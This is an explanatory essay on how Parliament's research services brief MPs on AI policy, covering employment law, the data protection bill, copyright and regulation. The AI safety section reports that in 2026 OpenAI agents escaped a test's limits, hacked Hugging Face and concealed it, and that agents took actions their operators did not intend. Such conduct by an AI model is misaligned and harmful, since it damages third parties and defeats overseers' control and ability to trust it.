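# House of Commons Library briefings on AI regulation and safety

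## What the House of Commons Library is and the rules it writes under

The House of Commons Library is the research and information service of the UK Parliament's elected chamber. Its staff are impartial officials of the House who work for MPs of all parties. They answer MPs' questions in private and publish free papers on bills, policies and debates. Since 2023 they have written regularly about artificial intelligence (AI), covering what the technology is, which laws already apply to it, what ministers propose, and what critics and supporters think of those proposals.

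*How to use the Commons library* (Young, 2020) dates the House of Commons Library's original rooms to 1828 and its research service to 1946. Besides researchers, the Library employs statisticians, librarians, indexers and communications staff. Counts of its subject specialists vary. *The work of Research* (Dickson, 2025), a set of slides by the Library's Director of Research, gives about 100 researchers in eight subject teams. *Behind the Scenes at the House of Commons Library* (Skellett, 2025), a Durham University librarian's account of an open day, gives 90, and *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* (Maisuria, 2025) gives 80.

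Most of what the Library's specialists write never becomes public. They answer more than 20,000 requests a year, according to Dickson, and 3,715 came in the first 100 days after the 2024 election. The answers are confidential, and the deadlines can be very short. Skellett heard of requests arriving within two hours of a debate. An MP may therefore have had a private answer about AI from the same specialist who wrote the public paper, without anyone outside being able to tell.

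The Library publishes research briefings, debate packs and Insights. A research briefing is a numbered paper on a bill or a policy, and the Library revises it under the same number. A research briefing on one bill is called a bill paper, and the Library tries to have it ready for second reading, the first debate on the bill's general principles. A debate pack is a short briefing for one scheduled debate that is not about a bill. Such debates may take place in the main chamber or in Westminster Hall, where a minister replies and MPs do not vote on the topic. Insights are short articles on current affairs. According to the Library's *How to search* page, the available briefings date from 1993, Insights from 2013 and debate packs from 2015.

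### The editorial policy

Under the House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy*, a paper's authors and the Director of Research decide what to include or omit, and when and how often to update the paper. The policy gives ministers and MPs no part in those decisions, although MPs' questions influence which subjects the Library covers.

On politically controversial topics, the Library says its authors "often" include a variety of views and sources so that MPs can see the range of opinion, but it does not promise that they always will. It does not adopt any of those views as its own. Its policy sets no number of views, no minimum space for a minority position, and no test for whether a topic is controversial. The policy leaves the author to decide, for example, whether to present the possibility that advanced AI could threaten humanity as a mainstream, contested or marginal concern.

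The Library gives priority to bills. It aims to cover every major government bill, and the top private members' bills (those from individual MPs rather than the government), in time for second reading. It also aims to produce shorter briefings for the most important debates on other matters. What else it produces depends on researchers' time and on parliamentary business, questions from MPs and their staff, topical issues, policy developments, new data and international events.

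This order of priority matters for AI because the Commons Library's rules don't guarantee a paper when ministers make policy without a bill. Somebody has to schedule a debate or ask enough questions, or a researcher has to find the time. For example, the Sunak government's March 2023 white paper proposed that existing regulators apply shared principles to AI, with no new statutory duty at first, according to the House of Lords Library (2023), the unelected chamber's separate research service.

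The date on a briefing marks its last significant amendment. Authors can fix typing errors or broken links without changing it. A paper dated October 2026 may consist largely of much older text. For example, in *All publications*, UK Parliament's running feed of parliamentary research, the briefing on AI regulation (CBP-10003) is dated 14 October 2026, two days later than the one on AI safety (CBP-12231), although its lower number shows that it is the older paper.

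The Library promises to consider and correct factual errors that members of the public point out, but it cannot always discuss their opinions of its research. It does not promise to flag corrections in the text or keep a public list of them, so someone who relied on an earlier version could easily miss a small correction.

### Impartiality, balance and completeness

An impartial briefing takes no side, but it can still be unbalanced, for example if it quotes four technology companies and one critic. Balance depends on which views appear and at what length. A paper that gives two camps equal space may also be incomplete, if it leaves out evidence that both would want to know about.

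The Commons Library's policy commits it to impartiality and accuracy but does not use the word "balance". The House of Lords Library offers its members information that is "politically balanced" as well as impartial. Neither service promises completeness, which would be unrealistic with these deadlines.

Maisuria's study is the best evidence on how researchers handle impartiality in practice. In 2024 Maisuria, an education professor on a parliamentary fellowship, surveyed 47 staff of the unit that contains the Library and interviewed 19. Eleven respondents would use politically partial research but set opposing views beside it and acknowledge the bias. Three would not use academics with political viewpoints. Another nine would consider impartiality but did not say what difference it would make. Although the staff work under one policy, the first two approaches could produce noticeably different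 papers on the same subject.

Some of the staff recognised that setting one view against another can give a fringe position the same weight as an established one, simply because the author wants to look even-handed. One interviewee dealt with this by reporting what most people in a field think and then giving the counterpoint a line or two. An internal handbook from 2017 recommends checking that sources are authoritative, objective, relevant, timely and accurate. Maisuria found that applying the checks still takes judgement, as well as time, which researchers often lack.

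Time also affects whose views get into a briefing. Several interviewees preferred think tanks to academics because think tanks publish quickly and write for lay readers. Their politics are also easier to spot, and so easier to balance. One interviewee observed that campaign groups and charities seem to employ people whose job is to know when the debates are. If that is typical, an organisation with a parliamentary officer has a better chance of appearing in a briefing than a university group with stronger evidence but no such officer. The effect could well be strong in AI policy, which has many well-organised companies and campaigners, though Maisuria did not study AI briefings.

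Limited access to sources also makes briefings less complete. The Library subscribed to 27 academic periodicals, and many articles were behind paywalls. Research staff made only 18 inter-library loan requests in the first three months of 2025. One interviewee had heard colleagues describe points they would have included if they could have got hold of the source. The participants were volunteers, and the largest group, 14 people, worked on social policy, so the numbers are a rough guide to the whole service.

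### AI tools in the Library's own work

The Library also has a published statement on its own use of AI, which it shares with the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). The statement allows staff to use AI tools to help find information, refine drafts and improve accessibility. Human staff must write and peer review every publication, and decide what to include or omit and when to update it. The Library accepts full responsibility for whatever it publishes.

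The division is not entirely clear-cut, because a tool that helps find information affects what an author has to choose from, even if the author makes every choice. The statement also does not commit the Library to disclosing where staff used AI in each paper. In 2024, Maisuria's interviewees already named ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot among their sources.

Outsiders cannot measure how much the Library uses AI. In *House of Commons*, a written answer for the commission that oversees the House's administration, Smith (2025) told MPs that every official has access to Copilot Chat and that nobody keeps records of how they use it. Davies (2026), the Clerk Assistant of the Commons, gives more detail in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*. The Library has written guidance for its researchers on prompts and other topics. It is testing semantic search, which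 matches meaning instead of exact words, and looking for ways to help produce papers "without introducing bias or errors".

One pilot used a Copilot agent to search and analyse the research service's internal document site. Davies reported promising results from very little setup, but gave no accuracy figures. Parliament has paused the full rollout of Copilot while staff check that the tool will not expose privileged documents. Parliament still hopes to have 1,000 active users by April 2027.

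### POST, the Lords Library and select committees

POST works more slowly and mainly for a different audience, the select committees of both Houses. These are cross-party groups of members that take evidence on a subject and, unlike the Library, make recommendations. According to POST's *Editorial policy*, POST authors often interview people in universities, industry, government and charities, and may ask outside experts to review a draft. A POSTnote, POST's main type of briefing, usually takes three months to produce, according to *How to Write a Policy Briefing* (POST, 2020).

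For its paper on AI policy, PN708, for example, POST reviewed the literature and interviewed stakeholders. It thanked 19 people by name, including people from Google DeepMind, the civil liberties group Liberty and the Trades Union Congress. Eight of them, including one from Google, also reviewed the paper. The Commons Library, by contrast, uses its own staff for peer review.

POST's method makes its briefings less current, because it does not normally update them, whereas the Commons Library frequently updates its own. An MP who wants a careful account of the research may do better with POST, but the Library will usually be more useful for finding out what ministers announced last month. Library researchers also rely on POST for academic work. Of the 31 who answered Maisuria's question, 21 wanted POST's knowledge exchange unit to forward research to them, partly because its selection reassured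 them about quality.

The House of Lords Library does much the same job for the Lords as the Commons Library does for the Commons. According to its *Research Briefings* page, it produces a paper on every major item of Lords business. The two libraries share material. For a Lords debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023, the Lords Library took its definitions from a recent Commons Library paper, which it credited. The Commons Library defined narrow AI as AI that performs a specific task, such as speech recognition, and cannot adapt to another. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can undertake any intellectual task a human can, and said nobody had yet achieved it. It had drawn on research from Stanford University and elsewhere.

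Borrowing of this kind saves time and gives both Houses a common vocabulary. It also makes agreement between two parliamentary papers weak evidence that either is right, because one may have copied the other.

The same Lords paper shows how a library's work differs from a select committee's. In January 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined a government plan to let AI developers mine copyrighted text and data for any purpose. The committee called the plan "misguided" and urged the government to pause it immediately. Ministers then dropped the proposed copyright exception. The House of Lords Library reported the criticism, the demand and the government's reply without adding a verdict of its own.

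### How the three services share the subject

Parliament's publications feed shows roughly how much of this output concerns AI. It has 347 entries for 5 October to 4 December 2026, and seven of them mention AI in the title. Seven of the other entries repeat a web address already in the list, usually because somebody changed a title.

| Service | Entries | Without repeated addresses | Titles naming AI |
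|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Library | 274 | 269 | 3 |
| Lords Library | 61 | 59 | 2 |
| POST | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 347 | 340 | 7 |

That is about 2% either way. However, the window is based on the date the feed imported each item, and both POST papers came out in August but entered the feed two months later. Counting by publication date leaves five AI titles among 338 entries, none of them from POST.

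The Commons Library, the Lords Library and POST mostly cover different subjects. The Commons Library has the October papers on AI regulation and AI safety, plus an economic update on how information technology and AI contribute to growth. The Lords Library has one paper on whether AI is weakening the value of a degree and another on children, which covers AI alongside screens and social media. Both POST papers are also about young people. Only the Commons Library put regulation or safety in a title in these two months, but seven titles are too few to show a settled division of labour.

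The total of 347 should also be treated with caution, because the feed includes revisions and routine statistics as well as new papers. This may be why it lists 269 separate Commons Library items in two months, far more than the 50 or so new or updated publications a month given in Dickson's slides.

Counting papers by title also understates the coverage. The count leaves out Commons Library papers on data centres, connected and autonomous vehicles, and smart glasses, as well as a POST paper on digital sovereignty. AI is relevant to all of these subjects, but none of the papers has "AI" in its title.

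## AI briefings from 2017 to the 2024 election

The House of Commons Library's early papers on AI were mainly about jobs. After the June 2017 election, the Library published a short article on automation in its Key Issues 2017 series. The article covered robots and software that can perceive their surroundings, reason and adapt. Its examples included a driverless Nissan on London roads and "Amelia", a program that Enfield Council was training to answer simple customer queries.

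The studies in the article estimated that between 10% and 35% of existing UK jobs were at high risk of automation over the coming decades. The Library warned that none of them counted the new jobs that might appear. They also considered what was technically possible rather than what employers would find worth paying for. Outside the car industry, Britain had 33 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2015, compared with 93 in the US and 170 in Germany.

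These cautions were sensible, but the article's suggestion that jobs needing more education might be safer has held up less well. By July 2023 the House of Lords Library was briefing members on an analysis by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which found that higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed to large language models (AI systems that process and generate text).

The Library's first full briefing on AI appears to be *Artificial intelligence and automation in the UK* (Points and Potton, 2017), numbered CBP-8152 and dated 21 December 2017. Most of its sources concern jobs, skills and research funding, and they include employment forecasts from Oxford researchers, Deloitte, PwC and the OECD. It also cites a report on robotics and AI by the Commons Science and Technology Committee at least ten times.

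Other references cover data protection, biased algorithms, driverless vehicles, autonomous weapons and Bill Gates's idea of taxing robots. One is a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people, so the Library had at least come across the question of very advanced AI. A reference list is only a rough guide to a paper's priorities, but this one suggests that in 2017 the Library saw AI largely as a matter for the economy and the labour market.

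### The 2023 white paper

By 2023 ministers had a general policy on AI. On 29 March they presented to Parliament the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). This white paper set out five principles, which the law firm Macfarlanes lists in *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?*:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable.
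- Organisations should be suitably transparent about their AI and able to explain its decisions.
- AI should treat people fairly.
- Organisations should oversee their AI systems, and someone should answer for the results.
- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and obtain redress.

The plan relied on existing regulators. For example, the data protection regulator would apply the principles to the use of personal data. Ministers proposed no new AI law for the time being. According to another law firm, Wiggin, when parliamentary time allowed, ministers might give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles. The consultation closed on 21 June 2023.

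The Library does not appear to have written a separate briefing on the white paper. This fits its practice of putting bills first, since no bill accompanied the white paper. The Library covered the policy in papers on other subjects, including its August 2023 briefing on employment law. *Artificial intelligence*, a reading list published in August 2024, after Rishi Sunak had left office, also covered government policy.

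On 28 June 2023 the House of Commons Library published a debate pack on AI in general for a debate in the main chamber the next day. The consultation had closed a week earlier, so respondents could not use the pack.

That summer, the House of Lords Library also borrowed the Commons Library's definitions of machine learning and deep learning. Machine learning is a method of achieving narrow AI in which a system learns from examples, without explicit instructions for everything it does. Deep learning is a type of machine learning loosely modelled on the brain. It underlies "foundation models", such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large datasets and can adapt them to many tasks.

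These definitions don't fit together very well. The Library defined narrow AI as unable to adapt to another task, but foundation models can adapt. They also didn't count as artificial general intelligence, which the Library said nobody had achieved. ChatGPT, the system many MPs would have had in mind in 2023, therefore had no clear place in the scheme.

### AI at work

On 11 August 2023 the Library published *Artificial intelligence and employment law*. A summary reposted by Movement to Work, a youth employment charity, defines algorithmic management as the use of AI or other algorithms by employers to manage workers. Employers were using such tools in three broad areas:

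- **Recruitment:** writing job adverts, finding candidates, filtering CVs and scoring tests automatically. Global Workplace Insider's *Artificial intelligence and employment law* (2023) adds chatbots that guide candidates through an application.
- **Task allocation and performance management:** scheduling shifts and assessing how well people work.
- **Surveillance and monitoring:** tracking workers to check their productivity or protect their health and safety.

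SMB's *Artificial intelligence and employment law* reported that the tools were more common in large companies, particularly in professional and technical industries. The UK had no dedicated AI legislation, as POST also noted, so the Library examined how general employment, equality and data protection law applied to the tools.

To see how these laws fit together, suppose a warehouse worker has four years' service. Her employer's software scores her productivity at 41 out of 100, and the company dismisses anyone who scores below 50. Her manager signs the dismissal letter without knowing how the software calculated her score.

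The Library treated the Employment Rights Act 1996 as relevant where AI had played a part in a dismissal, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Artificial intelligence and connected tech*. An employee dismissed in this way could claim unfair dismissal under the Act. The employer must then show that it dismissed her for a reason the Act accepts, such as capability, and a tribunal decides whether it acted reasonably. If nobody can say what the AI software measured, the employer will struggle to show that her work was poor or that she had a fair chance to respond. In 2023, employees normally needed two years' service to bring this claim.

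The Equality Act 2010, which has no such waiting period, prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as age, sex or race. The Library noted that AI tools can be biased because of the way developers train them, and that using a biased tool may be unlawful unless employers take care to minimise the bias. Suppose the software deducts points for time away from the scanner, and the worker has a disability that requires extra breaks. The company might try to justify the rule as a proportionate way of running the warehouse, but it would struggle to do so if it cannot identify the rule. The worker may not be able to identify it either, and she needs some evidence of discrimination to begin making her case.

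Employment contracts also contain an implied duty of mutual trust and confidence, which the Library linked to employers' need to be able to explain their decisions. The duty would help her more if the company had used the score to cut her shifts or bonus, because courts do not normally award damages under it for the way an employer dismisses someone.

Wrigleys' *House of Commons Library publishes paper on AI and employment law* (2023) notes that data protection law also applies. At the time, the law restricted serious decisions that organisations made solely by automated means. If a manager had signed off on a decision, the worker could argue that the signature was a formality and that the software had really made the decision.

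An unexplained score does not by itself make the dismissal unlawful, but it leaves the employer in a weak position to defend an unfair dismissal claim. It may also hide the evidence the worker needs to prove discrimination.

The Library set out the views of various political and interest groups, according to SMB, and proposed no changes of its own. Future of Work Hub's *Artificial intelligence and employment law* includes the March 2023 white paper in its account of the reform plans. The white paper would have given regulators principles on transparency and redress to apply, but the warehouse worker would have had no new right to sue and would still have gone to a tribunal under the same Acts. Labour MPs had already proposed more detailed workplace principles, which the Library had reported in June in a paper on the government's data protection bill.

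### Automated decisions in the data protection bill

The Library wrote at least three papers on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, partly because ministers introduced it twice. The first, dated 31 August 2022, was for a second reading that ministers cancelled after Liz Truss won the Conservative leadership. The second, dated 28 March 2023, gave the policy background to the replacement bill. The third, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (Woodhouse, 2023), dated 9 June 2023, described the second reading debate and the work of the public bill committee, the MPs who examined the bill line by line.

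The most important part for AI was clause 11. Under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), organisations could not make significant decisions about people solely by automated means unless the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person gave explicit consent. Clause 11 would have lifted this restriction except for decisions using especially sensitive "special category" data, which would still have needed explicit consent, or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

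In return, clause 11 contained safeguards. The organisation would have to tell people it had made such a decision about them, let them comment on it and contest it, and allow them to obtain human intervention. A decision counted as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it had a legal or similarly serious effect. Ministers could later use regulations to change what counted as similarly serious.

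The effect on the warehouse worker would have depended largely on whether her manager's signature counted as meaningful involvement. If it did not, clause 11 would have made it easier for the company to automate her dismissal lawfully, while giving her the right to contest it.

Stephanie Peacock, Labour's shadow minister, tried to amend the clause in committee. John Whittingdale, the data minister, opposed every change, and the committee voted each one down. Woodhouse recorded the arguments and votes.

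| Labour amendment | Intended effect | Minister's reply | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Give the same rights to "decision subjects", people affected by an automated decision that did not use their own data | The term "data subject" already covered them | 10–7 |
| 77 | Make organisations tell people about their rights without waiting for a request | The bill already required them to give people information as soon as practicable after a decision | 10–7 |
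| 76 | Make ministers consult the regulator and others, who would publish their views, before changing the safeguards | Clause 44 already required consultation | 10–6 |
| 75 | Make the regulator write a statutory code on terms such as "meaningful human involvement" | Non-statutory guidance would be easier to update | 10–6 |
| 121 and 122 | Make ministers consider ten principles on digital technology at work when writing regulations | Clause 11 had safeguards, and other laws also covered workplaces | 10–6 |

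The argument over amendment 78 was partly about how algorithms work. Peacock pointed out that developers increasingly train an algorithm on one group of people and use it to reach conclusions about another. Someone could then be seriously affected by an automated decision even if the system had not specifically used their data. Whittingdale replied that anyone an organisation could identify from the personal data it held was already a data subject. His reply is fairly strong because Labour's own definition also covered only identifiable people. Woodhouse gave both positions and did not say which was legally correct.

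The ten workplace principles came closest to addressing the problem of the unexplained score. Under these principles, workers would know when and why their employer was using an algorithm, and employers would consult workers before introducing one that could significantly affect them. The eighth principle included a right to a written explanation of a decision. However, the amendments would only have required ministers to "have regard" to the principles when making regulations, so the warehouse worker could not have used the principles to demand an explanation even if the amendments had passed.

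Woodhouse reported a good range of party opinion. At second reading, Labour's Lucy Powell objected that the bill weakened protections against automated decisions, and the SNP's Carol Monaghan was concerned that it would allow such decisions in more situations. Layla Moran of the Liberal Democrats had wider concerns about people's data rights. Julia Lopez, for the government, defended the bill as more flexible and focused on innovation.

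The pages on clause 11 include much less from outside Parliament, and name no employer, union, academic or campaign group. Woodhouse mentioned the Trades Union Congress, the Public Law Project and the consumer group Which?, but only because Peacock cited them on another clause. The committee had spent its first two sittings questioning expert witnesses, whose evidence could have supplied some outside views.

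The paper's summary is also a poor guide to what the bill would have done about AI. It covers digital identity checks, fines for nuisance calls, cookie pop-ups and the registration of births and deaths, but leaves out automated decisions. It mentions AI only once, when it gives ministers' aim of increasing confidence in the technology. In *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a note for the Lords second reading, the campaigner Tennison called the bill the only legislation in that Parliament directly relevant to AI regulation and argued that parts of it conflicted with the white paper.

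The bill passed the Commons on 29 November 2023 and reached its Lords committee stage on 20 March 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. RPC's *Status update on the UK's new Data (Use and Access) Bill* notes that it then failed to get through the "wash-up", the last few days before an election, when the parties agree which bills to finish. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024. The next government returned to the subject in what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

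Woodhouse's paper is still dated 9 June 2023, although its summary was updated that December. According to the summary, the bill reached the Lords on 6 December and was due to have its second reading there on 19 December. The summary does not mention that the bill later failed.

### The Bletchley summit and online misinformation

While the data bill was still in the Commons, the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It also launched the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced AI models. Neither required a bill, and the Library does not appear to have written a separate paper on either at the time.

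The technology page of the House of Commons Library lists 15 items from September 2023 to August 2024. Ten of them are about broadband, mobile phones or telecoms networks. The only one with AI in its title is *AI in society*, a short article from 16 July 2024, twelve days after the election. The list is not conclusive, because the Library redates papers when it revises them significantly, so an older AI briefing could now appear under a later date. A paper on the summit could also be filed under another subject.

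MPs could read the government's own accounts. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a ministerial statement from the week after the summit, in which the minister was "proud to share what the UK has achieved". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is a booklet by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set up the institute. An impartial briefing would have been useful because ministers were describing the success of their own projects.

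On 15 January 2024 the Library published a debate pack on misinformation and disinformation in "filter bubbles", where people mostly see material that matches their existing views. The pack was for a Westminster Hall debate led by the Conservative MP John Penrose the following afternoon. AI was relevant to the debate because the algorithms that choose what people see online can contribute to such bubbles. But the pack's title and summary do not mention AI, elections or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), although a general election was due within about a year.

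Six months earlier, in July 2023, the House of Lords Library had reported that several commentators expected AI to have a significant effect on campaigning in 2024, perhaps for the first time, particularly in the US presidential election.

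## AI briefings since the 2024 election

On 20 August 2024, weeks after the July election, the Library published *Artificial intelligence*, which became its general guide to AI policy. The Library called it a reading list, but its summary also explained how AI systems learn, how the UK regulates them and what the new Labour government planned.

The Library said more than once that the UK had no law specific to AI. Existing law applied according to how people used the technology. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans has to follow the same financial services law as if its staff made the decisions. Some regulators had a wider role, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law and had published guidance on explaining decisions made with AI.

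The Sunak government planned to keep this arrangement. In February 2024 it said it would legislate only when "confident that it is the right thing to do". Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. If a hospital used a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, for example, the Conservative plan would have relied mainly on health care regulators, while Labour's would have placed duties on OpenAI.

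The reading list also covered safety. The Library described the "black box problem", in which nobody can trace how a system reached its decision, and explained how training data can carry past discrimination into new decisions. It reported a "contentious debate" about how likely humans were to lose control of a highly advanced system. It also cited a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, against losing sight of the harms that existing systems can cause.

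### From reading list to regulation paper

By 31 March 2026 the paper had a new title, *AI regulation in the UK*, and a named author (Rough 2026). It kept several passages from the reading list almost word for word, including the definition of AI and the sentence on the Johnson and Sunak governments' "more comprehensive regulatory framework". Two parts still consisted of further reading. It is much more likely that the Library revised one continuing paper, CBP-10003, than that it copied all this into a new publication.

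The contents list of the March edition shows how Rough divided the subject.

| Part | Starts on page | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | 6 | 5 pages |
| Conservative governments, 2021 to 2024 | 11 | 2 pages |
| Labour government: AI regulation | 13 | 2 pages |
| Labour government: AI policy | 15 | 6 pages |
| Stakeholder commentary on regulation | 21 | 1 page |
| European legislation and treaties | 22 | 2 pages |
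| Further reading | 24 | 3 pages or more |

The briefing gives Labour's AI policy three times as much space as its AI regulation. This suggests ministers had worked much more on other plans for AI than on the binding rules in their manifesto. The briefing covers outside opinion on regulation in about a page and lists more commentary under further reading.

Rough also improved on the Library's 2023 definitions, which had no clear category for ChatGPT. She kept narrow AI and added generative AI, which creates new content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which makes autonomous decisions. The categories overlap because developers often build agents on generative models, but they let MPs classify the AI systems in the news.

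Rough referred readers to a separate paper for AI safety, a subject the reading list had covered alongside regulation. Dividing the subjects makes each paper easier to use, but it also separates the question of whether Britain needs an AI law from much of the evidence on how dangerous AI might be. An MP preparing for a debate on regulation therefore needs both papers.

The Library revised the regulation paper again on 14 October 2026, and the new date means that the changes were significant. Neither UK Parliament's publications feed nor the Library's technology page lists the changes, so an MP who had relied on the March edition would have to compare the two texts to find them. The Library may have revised the paper again since then. By 2 December the technology page listed it above two papers dated 23 and 25 November, although the feed still dated it 14 October.

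### The AI safety briefing

The Library's new safety briefing followed several AI incidents over the summer. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for the UK's safety framework and whether companies had to report such events. She also asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough, or whether ministers were considering new legal requirements.

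Onwurah also raised a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. She asked for a reply by 18 September.

Three days after the letter, Narayan (2026) told MPs in a statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had all reported incidents in which AI agents took actions their operators had not intended. He also cited AISI tests showing that the length of cyber tasks the leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend.

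Rough's *AI safety* (12 October 2026) uses the minister's description of the incidents. Its number, CBP-12231, is in the same run as other Library papers from that week, so it is a new publication. It isn't a revision of the safety paper mentioned in the March edition, at least not under the same number, and its web page lists no predecessor.

The Library kept its basic definition of safety from 2024, which it took from the government: the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough explained that this means making systems that benefit people and act in line with human values. She added that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

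Part of the disagreement is about what to test. Technical approaches aim to make the AI system itself reliable and secure, usually by evaluating it before release. A "sociotechnical" approach also examines the setting in which people use it. For example, a tool for reading scans might perform well in a laboratory, but tired doctors at a busy hospital might stop checking its answers. A sociotechnical test could reveal this danger even if a technical test found nothing wrong.

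The risks in the briefing's summary range from everyday errors to human extinction:

- **Bias:** A model trained on data that underrepresents some groups may serve them badly. Rough's example is a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic patients.
- **Lack of transparency:** If nobody can explain an output, it is hard to hold anyone to account for it.
- **Misuse:** AI can make cyberattacks quicker and easier, and could help someone develop a biological weapon. Commercial systems usually have filters against harmful content, but these can fail.
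- **Superintelligence:** A hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans might be impossible to control. If it did not share human values, some people argue, it could threaten humanity's existence.

Rough wrote, without taking a side, that people still debate whether superintelligence is possible and, if so, whether anyone could control it. But she treated the concern as politically important because it had led governments and major developers to discuss slowing AI development and setting global safety standards. She linked to a *Guardian* article about Anthropic researchers and to an essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.

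The Hugging Face hack does not fit neatly into this list. It was not ordinary misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and the agents were not superintelligent. Rough described the hack, including the agents' steps to conceal it, only at the end of her account of governance, so someone who read just the summary's section on risks might think that losing control of AI was still purely hypothetical.

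The summary's account of AISI is short and fairly flattering. Rough wrote that the UK was the first state to set up a body to work on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest, and explained that AISI tests models before and after release. Her links on this point lead to government pages and AISI's own site. The description is useful but omits that AISI has no legal power to insist on access to a model. A company can decline to cooperate, which makes Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments important.

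The summary has even less on international governance. It mentions global safety summits and the discussions about slowing development, but no treaty or international body. By contrast, the government's speaker in a Lords debate on 4 June had referred to a UN panel on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and work at the OECD, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The Library's regulation paper has two pages on European legislation and treaties, which is another reason to read the two papers together.

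Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published in December 2026, urges the UK government to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI. It warns that these would need the support of the United States and China.

### The promised AI bill

Rough reported in October that the government had not introduced the law it had promised on the most powerful models. Instead, it had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not yet used these powers. Their existence makes the Library's earlier statement that the UK has no AI-specific legislation slightly too simple, but they fall short of the manifesto promise because a rule against illegal images would not necessarily require OpenAI to show that a new model was safe before releasing it.

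Two select committees wanted Parliament to go further. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that AI developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers and new legislation covering the whole AI supply chain. The government had two months to respond.

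The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered AI safety on 13 October, the day after the Library published its briefing. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee said it had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and had then questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

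The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no statutory powers to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. The first two relate directly to what Onwurah had asked the minister in September. The Library's safety briefing was published too early to cover the report, so an MP who relied on it in December would have missed the committee's findings.

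There was still no sign of an AI bill in early December. UK Parliament's feed for 5 October to 4 December includes Commons Library papers on energy, housing and armed forces bills, but none on an AI bill. The Library tries to cover every major government bill before second reading, so this is reasonable evidence that no major government bill on AI reached that stage in those two months.

### Copyright and training data

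The general AI papers are less helpful on whether developers may train models on copyright works without permission, one of the main parliamentary disputes over AI after the election. The summaries of the 2024 reading list and the 2026 safety briefing do not mention copyright, and neither do the policy headings in the March 2026 regulation paper.

The House of Lords Library's *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025), a dedicated paper for peers, appeared on 27 January 2025, during a government consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The consultation offered four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception for AI training, or, as the government preferred, creating an exception from which rights holders could opt out.

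If a composer puts recordings of her songs online, a developer normally needs her permission to copy them for AI training, unless a copyright exception applies. Under an exception with an opt-out, the developer could copy the songs unless she had reserved her rights. To do that, she would have to know about the system and use it correctly. Even then, she could not easily tell whether a developer had respected her choice unless the developer disclosed what it had used.

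Developers had a practical case for a copyright exception, since they train models on enormous collections of material, and finding and paying every rights holder could be slow and expensive. They also wanted clear rules on what they could lawfully copy. Rights holders replied that this convenience would come at their expense, and that they could not negotiate licences or enforce their rights without knowing which works a company had taken.

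The House of Lords Library's short summary set out the current law and the proposed opt-out without supporting either side, but its subtitle, "Impact on creative industries", frames the issue from the rights holders' point of view. A paper called "Access to training data" would probably have opened with different evidence.

The argument then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. On 22 May 2025 a speaker in the Commons objected that the bill "was never intended to be about" AI and copyright, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. On 2 June Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, moved a new transparency amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). The amendment would have required a minister to tell the Commons how widely AI developers were infringing copyright, and to bring forward a draft bill on the works they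 used.

The bill passed between the Houses several times before they agreed. On 10 June Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, asked MPs to reject Kidron's amendment and offered changes of his own, as Westminster Brief records. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) reports that the Houses settled the text the next day. Rights holders did not get the transparency duty they wanted, but the government had to produce an economic impact assessment within nine months of the bill becoming law. It also had to report on the use of copyright works in AI development.

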